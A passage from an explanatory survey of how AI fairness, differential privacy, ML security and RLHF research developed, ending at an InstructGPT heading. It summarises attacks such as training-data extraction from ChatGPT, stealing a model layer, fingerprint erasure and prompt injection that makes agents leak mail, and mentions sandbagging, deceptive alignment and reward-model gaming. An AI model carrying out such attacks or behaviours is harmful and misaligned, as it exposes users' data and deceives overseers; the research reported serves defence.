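Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with four quantities, which anyone can calculate for a tool that flags some people as likely to reoffend:

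- The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people not flagged among those who do reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *p* × *N* and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N*. By the definition of PPV, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives:

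FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A reoffends but only a fifth of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
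| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| PPV | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| FNR | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| FPR | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The formula gives the same answers, 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

A designer could make the error rates equal instead. With an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the tool would wrongly flag 100 people in group A and 160 in group B. A flag would be right 75% of the time in group A and 43% of the time in group B. The FNR, the FPR and the share of flags that are right can all match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

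Chouldechova's formula applies to a yes-or-no flag. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores. A risk score is calibrated if its percentages are accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people given a 70% risk in either group do reoffend. If base rates differ, an imperfect score that is calibrated must make unequal errors, meaning that the average score for reoffenders, for everyone else, or for both differs between the groups.

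In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, even a tool with the same PPV and FNR for both groups would wrongly flag Black defendants at about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was about 1.9, so the different base rates account for much but not all of the gap. A court also can't use the formula to decide which kind of equality to prefer.

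Theorists could work on this problem without answering that question. They could prove which criteria conflict, calculate how much each one reduces accuracy, and design algorithms to satisfy whichever criterion someone chose. At NeurIPS in 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro published a method for equalising error rates.

It is hard to say how much ProPublica's investigation helped the area. It gave researchers a public controversy and a dataset, and gave journalists and officials a reason to care about the researchers' papers. But Hardt and Barocas had held the first workshop 17 months earlier, so many of the people who could respond already knew one another. Researchers on adversarial examples had a workshop in 2007, but there were few of them until the subject involved deep networks. In both areas, workshops seem to have helped most once something else had interested many more people in the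 subject.

### The first conference

The first separate conference, then named FAT\*, took place at New York University's law school in February 2018. According to FAccT, a committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers, and the organisers expected more than 450 people. The organisers credited four years of FAT/ML and similar workshops on recommender systems and language processing. Foundations, Google and Facebook helped to pay for the conference. The committee gave best-paper awards to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and to a case study of a risk score at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania.

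The conference also published *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Gender Shades* gave the new conference a result that people outside the field could understand, but it first appeared there, so it can't explain why researchers founded the conference. Some of the companies improved their programs in response. Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* describes an audience divided between people who saw a victory for fair representation and people who found it hard to celebrate better surveillance technology.

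The main conferences rewarded fairness research too. In 2018 ICML gave a best-paper award to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues. They showed that a fairness rule for lending can hurt the group it is meant to help, because borrowers who cannot repay end up with worse credit scores. The fifth FAT/ML workshop (2018) took place in Stockholm the same week as ICML. In 2023 ICML gave *Learning Fair Representations* its Test of Time Award, which goes to a paper about ten years old. Like the awards for robustness, these prizes came after the area had started to grow.

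The separate conference has kept growing, as its programme chairs report in FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026):

| | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The fairness conference is about as selective as the main conferences but much smaller. Its attendance has grown less than its number of papers. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) gives an expected attendance of more than 500, not far above the 450 for 2018, though both are round numbers announced before the event.

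### Old datasets

Fairness researchers settled on a few datasets, though they never adopted a single leaderboard. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers from the conference's first four years. Of the 75 that used an existing dataset, 14 used Adult, 13 used ProPublica's COMPAS data and 8 used German Credit, a set of loan records. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original data about the real world.

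*Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) objected to the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 about a quarter of Americans in the relevant population earned that much, but only about one woman in nine did. A model that predicts that no woman has a high income is therefore right about almost 90% of women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the apparent effects of fairness methods changed. They also built several replacement tasks from larger and more recent census surveys.

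*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticised the use of COMPAS data. The data record arrests and charges, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch all the reoffenders in the first group and half of those in the second. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 20%, and researchers will find that fairness criteria conflict, which they would not find with better policing data. Bao and colleagues also argue that a better result on this benchmark is little evidence that courts become fairer, because judges decide how to use the scores.

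Researchers kept using the old datasets despite these criticisms. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports experiments on both the old and new versions of Adult, and on COMPAS and German Credit. It acknowledges the problems with the three older datasets but includes them as a "de facto benchmark." Koch and colleagues had found the same pattern across machine learning. The familiar datasets made fairness papers easy to compare, but a new method could do well on them without helping any borrower or defendant.

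### A home for law and social science

In its strategic plan, FAccT (2019) set out to be a "home" for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines. This affected its rules as well as its topics. Authors can submit papers in Word, which many lawyers and social scientists use, and can present work without publishing it in the proceedings, so they can still send it to a journal. In 2020 the organisers added sessions for criticising and rethinking the field's assumptions. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) describes these sessions as an attempt to start a discussion between disciplines.

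For 2026 the organisers also let authors revise papers after review, as journals usually do. FAccT (2025) explained that authors had sometimes lacked the chance to answer reviewers properly, which mattered especially at an interdisciplinary conference. Reviewers accepted 109 papers in the first round and asked for revisions to 304, of which they later accepted 216. Two thirds of the accepted papers went through this revision stage, which main conferences generally do not offer.

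Laufer and colleagues classed about 30% of the papers from 2018 to 2021 as humanities, social science or arts, and about 10% as law. In 2026, 100 of the 325 accepted papers listed law and policy, normative foundations, or power and practice as their main subject. Another 78 dealt with people's experiences of these systems. If reviewers at the main conferences mostly look for benchmark scores and theorems, as Diaz-Rodriguez argues, those conferences would probably not accept so much of this work.

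The founders knew that a separate conference could cut its members off from the rest of computer science, and one of the eight goals in the strategic plan was to "avoid being an island". When Laufer and colleagues surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT, one respondent worried that it isolated researchers concerned with values from the main technical community. Another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain", while others complained that the conference was still too technical. Respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but 3.11 for how mixing disciplines affected peer review. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the survey is better evidence of what people worried about than of how common each worry was.

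Other evidence suggests that the technical part of the field stayed at the main conferences. ICML continued to give awards to technical fairness papers. Laufer and colleagues mapped the papers that FAccT authors cite and those that cite FAccT. The most-cited paper on fairness in machine learning was by Hardt, Price and Srebro, from NeurIPS, and the most-cited paper on bias in computer vision was *Gender Shades*, so papers from both kinds of venue were part of the same literature. The map does not show how many machine learning researchers read FAccT's legal and qualitative work. A student who interviews people affected by a welfare algorithm can now publish at a selective conference, but will probably still struggle to impress a machine learning department.

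Some distance from other fields was deliberate. The strategic plan excluded "purely hypothetical" problems in favor of ones that were realistic in the near term. This may have widened the gap between ethics and safety researchers.

### Company money

Companies whose products FAccT researchers study have paid for much of the conference. In 2022 they gave 71% of its $365,000 in sponsorship, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). Sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's costs. A quarter of the 72 people on the steering committee had ties to frequent sponsors. These members included Barocas, who worked for Microsoft Research and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

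*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that companies use the conference to certify their commitment to ethics, while people harmed by algorithms have little say in it. Its main example is a 2021 paper in which Wilson and colleagues audited a hiring tool made by Pymetrics. The company paid for the research and limited its scope, and four of the eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. The tool met the "four-fifths" standard in US employment guidelines, under which a tool that selects 50% of applicants from the most successful group should select at least 40% from every other group. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

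Wilson and colleagues disclosed these ties in the published paper. Young and colleagues accept that independent auditors might have reached the same result, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the tool had failed. They also point out that reviewers, who did not see the authors' names, may not have known about the funding.

FAccT has sometimes refused company money. In 2021 it suspended Google's sponsorship after the company fired Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team (VentureBeat, *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*). The next year the steering committee rejected Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt concede that such votes may single out companies that have recently been in the news, even when other sponsors are similar.

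They still defend accepting company money. Without sponsorship, the 2022 conference would have fallen almost $200,000 short of its basic costs, and higher fees would have kept out students and people from poorer countries. Foundations are not fully independent of industry either, since many depend on fortunes made there, and relying on them would put the conference in competition with civil society groups for grants. Barocas and Hildebrandt compare company sponsorship to a tax on those who contribute most to the problems under study.

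FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers, prizes or speakers, and puts their money into a general fund. FAccT also requires authors whose papers are accepted to disclose who funded them and what part the funder played in the research. These rules make it harder for a sponsor to influence a particular decision. Respondents also told Laufer and colleagues they were concerned that company researchers avoid some questions altogether, which the rules do less to prevent. Larger sponsors receive contact details for attendees who agree to share them. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that this gives companies an advantage in recruiting, and proposed offering the same list to universities, governments and civil society.

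### An earlier field that faded

Researchers had worked on much of this mathematics before. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prompted psychologists and education researchers to ask whether tests for colleges and jobs discriminated against Black candidates. In 1966 Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if it consistently predicts a group's later results too high or too low. Over the next ten years others defined several of the criteria that machine learning researchers now use:

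| Early version | Criterion | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cole, 1973 | Among people who would succeed, the test selects the same share of every group | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | Among people the test selects, the same share of every group succeeds | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Cole's criterion, and the same for rejecting people who would fail | Equalised odds |

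In 1971, 45 years before the dispute over COMPAS, Richard Darlington proved that two of the definitions of test fairness then in use were incompatible unless the test predicted perfectly or the outcome was unrelated to group membership.

In 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Research on mathematical definitions of fairness then nearly stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell think this was largely because there were competing definitions and nobody could show when one was preferable to another. Several researchers at the time had concluded that the choice depended on values rather than statistics. Congress and the courts gave no clear answer either. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked test-takers against others in their own ethnic group, much as Friedler and colleagues would suggest for job candidates in 2014. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

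Schlenker's idea of focus may help explain the decline. Researchers on testing had plenty of results but no longer agreed on what would count as progress. Their successors in machine learning face the same disagreement, but their field has already lasted longer, and it received record submissions twelve years after the first workshop. An annual conference and a steady supply of new AI systems to study may have helped. A change of subject may also have helped, since the largest group of FAccT papers in 2026, 115 of 325, was about how to evaluate systems.

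One line of the earlier research survived. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed checking tests for bias one question at a time, and test designers still use this check to find questions they should examine or remove. A question counts as unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Designers can estimate ability from the score on the whole test, so they don't first have to agree on what makes a test fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell looked for a counterpart in machine learning that would check a model's individual inputs for bias in the same way, but they did not find one.

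## Privacy and security: definitions, proofs and demonstrated attacks

Neither privacy nor security researchers relied on a leaderboard to build their reputations. Privacy researchers mostly settled on one definition, differential privacy, whereas fairness researchers have several definitions of fairness and no agreed way to choose between them. Differential privacy dates from 2006, and theorists have been proving theorems about it ever since. Security researchers gained respect by attacking machine learning systems and showing what they could extract from them.

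### A definition of privacy

Removing names from a dataset does not make it private. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data released without names, by matching date of birth, sex and ZIP code to the voter roll. Publishing only statistics isn't safe either. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that anyone who gets enough answers about a database can reconstruct most of it, if the answers are accurate enough. A curator who wants to protect people therefore has to add error to the answers, and needs to know how much.

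Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, worked this out for a trusted curator who computes the true answer to a question, adds random noise and returns the total. Their definition of privacy compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs:

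Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less any one person's data can affect the output. The definition does not prevent people from learning general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, is a simple example. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. Either reply is at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

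The researcher can still estimate how many people cheated. If 300 of 1,000 people have cheated on an exam, the researcher can expect 300 × 3/4 + 700 × 1/4 = 400 yeses. If nobody had cheated, the coins would produce an average of 250 yeses, and each cheater adds an average of half a yes, so the researcher estimates (400 − 250) × 2 = 300 cheaters. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 27 people.

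A trusted curator can give much more accurate answers. Dwork and colleagues scaled the noise to the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at the same ε the curator's answer has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people. But everyone has to give the curator their true answer.

### Why theorists could build on it

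Two hospitals may each publish a dataset without names that is safe by itself, yet someone who was a patient at both may be identifiable from the combination. Differential privacy has a rule for combined releases, called composition. If one person's data can make any output of one release at most e^ε₁ times as likely, and any output of a second, independent release at most e^ε₂ times as likely, then the epsilons add, and the bound for the two together is e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). For example, a person who answers two surveys by randomised response, each with an ε of ln 3, has a total ε of ln 9, or about 2.2. A curator can therefore set a total "privacy budget" and divide it among many questions, and nothing anyone later does with the published answers will increase the total.

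Because of composition, a researcher could prove that one small procedure was private, and others could use it in a larger one without starting the proof again. Researchers could also look for better composition rules. In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan showed that the total privacy loss grows much more slowly if the curator accepts a tiny probability δ of a worse leak. For 10,000 computations at ε = 0.01, their bound gives a total of about 6.3 with δ at one in a million, compared with 100 from simple addition.

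In *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith let the amount of noise depend on the data as well as on the question, which often means less noise is needed. In the worst case, half of a town's residents earn nothing and half earn a million, and changing one person's record could move the median income from one extreme to the other. Noise large enough to hide that would make the answer useless. In a real town, one person barely moves the median, so much less noise is enough. But the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the data, so they set it using a bound on sensitivity (how much one person's record can change the answer) that changes only gradually from one dataset to the next.

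In 2017 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for their 2006 paper on differential privacy. Google and Apple were already using differential privacy by then, so the prize mostly confirmed the area's existing standing.

### Neural networks, phones and the census

In 2016 Abadi and colleagues at Google published DP-SGD, a practical way to train neural networks with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error on a small batch of examples. DP-SGD first shrinks any example's contribution that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no one person's data can change the model much, and then adds random noise to the batch's combined contribution. Training takes thousands of steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the method would have been impractical without tight composition rules.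 At ε = 8 their models reached 97% accuracy on the MNIST digits and 73% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks did much better.

Companies adopted differential privacy at about the same time. In 2014 Google described a system based on randomised response for collecting statistics from its Chrome browser, and in 2016 Apple announced one for iPhones. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census after its staff found that they could reconstruct many individual records from the tables published for 2010. Alabama sued to stop the change, partly because noise would make the figures for small areas less accurate, but a federal court declined to block it.

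Critics object that many deployments use an ε too large to guarantee much. If an attacker knows everyone else's data and thinks one person's record is equally likely to be yes or no, then after seeing the output the attacker can guess the record correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which approaches 1 as ε grows.

| Example | ε | e^ε | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict setting | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
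| Randomised response with coins | 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
| DP-SGD in 2016 | 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |
| 2020 census redistricting tables | 19.61 | about 330 million | over 99.99% |

The last two also allow a very small δ, which the table ignores. In 2017 Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software and found that it allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day, though each piece of data had an ε of only 1 or 2. Apple disputed their analysis. In 2021 Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argued that systems with settings like these are called differentially private but don't provide the guarantee that the term implies.

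Defenders reply that ε describes the worst case and that no real attacker knows everyone else's record. They add that earlier methods of protecting data gave no such figure for anyone to criticise. In 2019 Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public register in which organisations would disclose their values of ε and the reasons for them.

The first reply is partly right. Researchers can test it by attacking a privately trained model and measuring how much information leaks. A 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues, listed in Carlini's *List of Publications*, did this with ordinary datasets. When the attacker could see every update during training, the measured leakage nearly matched the theoretical limit. An attacker who sees only the finished model may learn much less, so how reassuring a large ε is depends on who can observe the training.

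Developers often get better accuracy by first training a model on text or images from the web, with no privacy protection, and using DP-SGD only for the final stage on sensitive data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, who are among the field's leading researchers, question whether anyone should call the result private, since web pages contain personal information too. They also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well such models would work on sensitive data, which may differ greatly from web data. And the models that gain most are too large to run on a user's own device, so people have to send their data to a company to use them.

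### What attackers demonstrated

Research on privacy attacks is also older than deep learning. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that anyone with a person's DNA could use a genetic study's published averages to tell whether that person was in the study. Being in a study of patients with a particular disease reveals a diagnosis, and the US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such averages. Working out whether a given record was in a dataset is called membership inference. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues did this to models built with commercial machine learning services. For models trained on shopping records, they guessed membership with a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

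Training-data extraction recovers the data itself. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues picked 1,800 passages generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in its training data. One contained a person's name, email address and phone number. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from openly available models. They also got ChatGPT to emit training data at 150 times its normal rate, although its developer had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every verbatim repetition, but the model still output the same information in slightly altered form.

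Model-stealing attacks target the model itself. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models from commercial prediction services. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover one whole layer of two small OpenAI language models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The attack also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, which OpenAI had not published. The researchers estimated that recovering the same layer of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The layer is a small part of a model, but OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response to the attack.

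Reviewers find results like these easy to accept because each one settles a specific claim. One recovered phone number disproves the claim that a model never reveals its training data. Reviewers don't first have to agree on which dataset is representative or which score matters, and the company can check the finding against its own records, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. Researchers also don't have to argue that an attack matters when millions of people use the product.

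A failed attack is much weaker evidence about privacy. In 2022 ICML gave an outstanding-paper award to Dong and colleagues, who reported that training a model on a condensed version of a dataset protected the people in it. They based this partly on the method's resistance to some existing membership inference attacks. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr found flaws in both the experiments and the theory, and concluded that the results gave no statistically significant evidence of better privacy than a naive alternative. DP-SGD was more accurate than the condensation method and leaked less. Work on defences against adversarial examples that turned out to be broken had made a similar mistake, and here too the reviewers missed it, as did an awards committee.

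### Venues that ask what the attacker can do

Much of this research appeared at security conferences, not machine learning ones. The *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) lists the "Big Four": the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), USENIX Security, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. These conferences are large and have their own prestige. IEEE has held its symposium since 1980, and the NDSS Symposium (2026) accepted 265 papers, including work on jailbreaks. Shokri and colleagues published at the IEEE symposium, and Abadi and colleagues at CCS. A machine learning researcher with an attack or a privacy method therefore did not have to persuade NeurIPS reviewers that the subject was respectable.

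These conferences expect authors to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Yao and Juarez did so in a study of "fingerprints", traces in an AI-generated image that identify the program that made it. They tested 14 ways of detecting these traces against attackers who wanted either to erase a fingerprint or to forge one. Attackers with full access to the detector often had success rates above 80% at erasing fingerprints, and those with limited access still succeeded over 50% of the time. Forging was harder than erasing. Without a threat model, researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether these fingerprints are secure, each with data to support them.

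A threat model can also show that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Many attacks send a system thousands of slightly different inputs, and researchers had rated these attacks by the total number of inputs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr pointed out that a real service may suspend an account that keeps submitting forbidden material, so the inputs it recognises as bad hurt the attacker far more than the others. They designed attacks that needed 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer of these bad inputs.

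AISec, a workshop held with CCS since 2008, is the oldest regular meeting in the area. Unlike most machine learning workshops, it publishes its papers in full in the conference proceedings. It had 24 papers in 2025 (*18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*) and 39 in 2026.

The area got its own conference much later. In May 2022, Papernot invited papers for the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), with the aim of building a "unified, coherent scientific community" (Papernot 2022, in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Researchers could also submit position papers and surveys that organise what is known. The first meeting was in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. The second, in Toronto, published 34 papers. Papernot was pleased that a community formed at workshops and other conferences now had "its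 own home" (quoted in Wyllie 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*).

The fourth and latest SaTML conference was in Munich in March 2026, with Konrad Rieck and Rachel Cummings as programme chairs, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). SaTML's *Program* (2026) numbers the posters for accepted submissions from 1 to 123. That suggests rapid growth since 2024, though the two figures may not count the same things.

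SaTML covers fairness and interpretability as well as security, but it has not drawn its authors away from other venues, as some people feared FAccT would. Carlini, for example, published at ICML, NeurIPS, USENIX Security and SaTML within two years. SaTML also isn't the reason the area became respectable, because DP-SGD, membership inference and the extraction of training data from GPT-2 all came before it.

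### Awards at the main conferences

Two of ICML's ten best papers in 2024 were about privacy and security, and neither needed a record benchmark score to win. One demonstrated an attack that stole a layer from OpenAI's models. The other questioned the field's own methods, criticizing "private" models trained on web data.

ICML has not repeated this. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists six outstanding papers, none on privacy or security. Both outstanding papers in 2026 were about diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers started with 53 candidates from all eight of the conference's subject areas. One criterion was interest "beyond a niche subcommunity", so a privacy paper has to appeal to people who don't work on privacy.

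One of the five honourable mentions in 2026 went to a paper in this area, in which Morris and colleagues separated what a language model memorises about particular training examples from what it learns about language in general. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. So few prizes are given each year that two in 2024 and one honourable mention in 2026 can't show whether the area's status is rising or falling.

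### Agents and the demand for security

Demand for this research has changed as companies have deployed language models as agents, which read documents and web pages and act on a user's behalf. A prompt injection that might make a chatbot write something foolish could make an agent with email access send the user's private messages to the attacker.

Meeting programmes changed quickly. Two of the three AISec keynotes were about agents in 2025, and both keynotes discussed them in 2026. The runners-up for AISec's 2026 paper awards included one paper that tested whether agents stay within the limits set for a task and another that tested attacks on their stored memory. The 2025 call for papers mentioned "safety and ethical issues" of generative AI in a single line. By 2026 the call had a section on AI safety, with topics such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its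 developers' goals, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test. IEEE lists a workshop on secure agents for its 2027 symposium.

A new annual conference started at Stanford in June 2026. *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (Stanford Security Lab, 2026) describes it as a response to the security problems that have come with the "explosive growth" of AI systems. Speakers came from universities and from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two talks reported prompt injections found on the live web. The program also included safety sessions, with talks on models that detect when they are being evaluated and on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general (Stanford Security Lab, 2026).

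Companies seem to want help with privacy and security. At SaTML, Rabieinejad Balagafsheh and colleagues reported on interviews and a workshop with 20 heads of information security in Canada, who ranked data leaks through everyday use of AI assistants among the most likely and most damaging threats. They were best prepared before a system went into use, when staff could review it, and worst prepared once it was running, because few teams recorded what their assistants were asked or what they did. The sample is small and from one country, but these are the people who would buy or commission defences.

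Demand alone doesn't produce working defences. Wang and colleagues, also at SaTML, report a filter that removes malicious instructions from documents and cuts the success rate of prompt injection to near zero on several benchmarks. Earlier defences with similar scores have often failed once attackers adapted to them, which was the subject of Nasr's talk at Stanford.

In a 2026 AISec keynote, Boris Köpf of Microsoft described an approach that relies less on the model. Information-flow control, an old idea in computer security, labels data and enforces fixed rules about where it can go. If an agent reads a confidential contract and then an untrusted web page, a rule outside the model could stop it from sending any of the contract to an outside address, even if the page has fooled it. Such a rule gives a firm guarantee about the flows it covers, but the designers still have to label the data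 correctly and leave the agent enough freedom to be useful.

### What each route needed

Differential privacy began without a large dataset, computing budget or corporate customer. Its founders had a series of failures to explain, including Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack, and they presented their definition at a cryptography conference, where a good definition already counted as a major contribution. Attack researchers needed targets, so they could attack commercial prediction services only after Google and Amazon began selling them, and a chatbot's memory only after chatbots were available. They also needed reviewers who would accept a successful attack as a research result, and security conferences had such reviewers long before machine learning conferences did.

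Theorems on differential privacy have stayed useful longer than the results of individual attacks. The composition rule of 2006 still holds and people still use it, whereas the price of stealing a layer from Ada is little guide to the security of a model released this year. Attack researchers have mainly accumulated methods, some of which now help test systems that were designed to be provably private. Membership inference began as a way to show that models leak, and privacy researchers now use it to audit DP-SGD, because a programmer can make mistakes when implementing an algorithm that has been proved private. Nasr and colleagues' audit exposed bugs of this kind that earlier audits had missed, and it needed only two training runs where older methods had needed thousands.

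## Learning from human feedback: an alignment method that became standard practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Researchers who worried about controlling very capable AI systems developed it from 2017. Companies adopted it because it made language models much more useful to customers, and machine learning textbooks now teach it as a routine technique. Few other ideas from alignment research have spread as far, but people who work on AI safety still disagree about whether its success made AI safer.

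### How it works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three steps for turning such a model into an assistant:

1. Developers train the model to imitate good answers to sample prompts (supervised fine-tuning).
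2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is:

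P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a customer asks how to clean a kettle. Answer A gives clear instructions and scores 1.5, while answer B is mostly off topic and scores 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65), or 73%, that a person will prefer A. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the person prefers A, the reward model's loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

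It is still only an approximation of what people want, and in the third step the language model may find strange answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the first step:

adjusted score = r(A) − β × ln(new probability of A / old probability of A)

With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 but has become 150 times as likely as before has a net score of 2.0 − 0.1 × ln 150, or about 1.5. An answer that scores 1.8 and is as likely as before has a net score of 1.8, so training favors it.

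### Backflips and Atari games

Researchers had trained programs on people's rankings since at least 2011, but on much smaller problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the idea work with deep networks. They wanted to train systems for tasks, such as scrambling an egg, where nobody knows how to write a formula for success. They linked this difficulty to the concern that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from ours.

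"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. These were existing benchmarks with their own scores, which the researchers hid from the program during training and then used to evaluate it. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the program did nearly as well as one trained on the benchmark score.

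The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The program improved substantially at most games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. At the driving game Enduro, it beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could pass any.

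The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and labour about $36 at the US minimum wage. These figures showed that human feedback was affordable for training deep networks, although it had looked too expensive before.

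When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, a problem that has persisted since.

### InstructGPT

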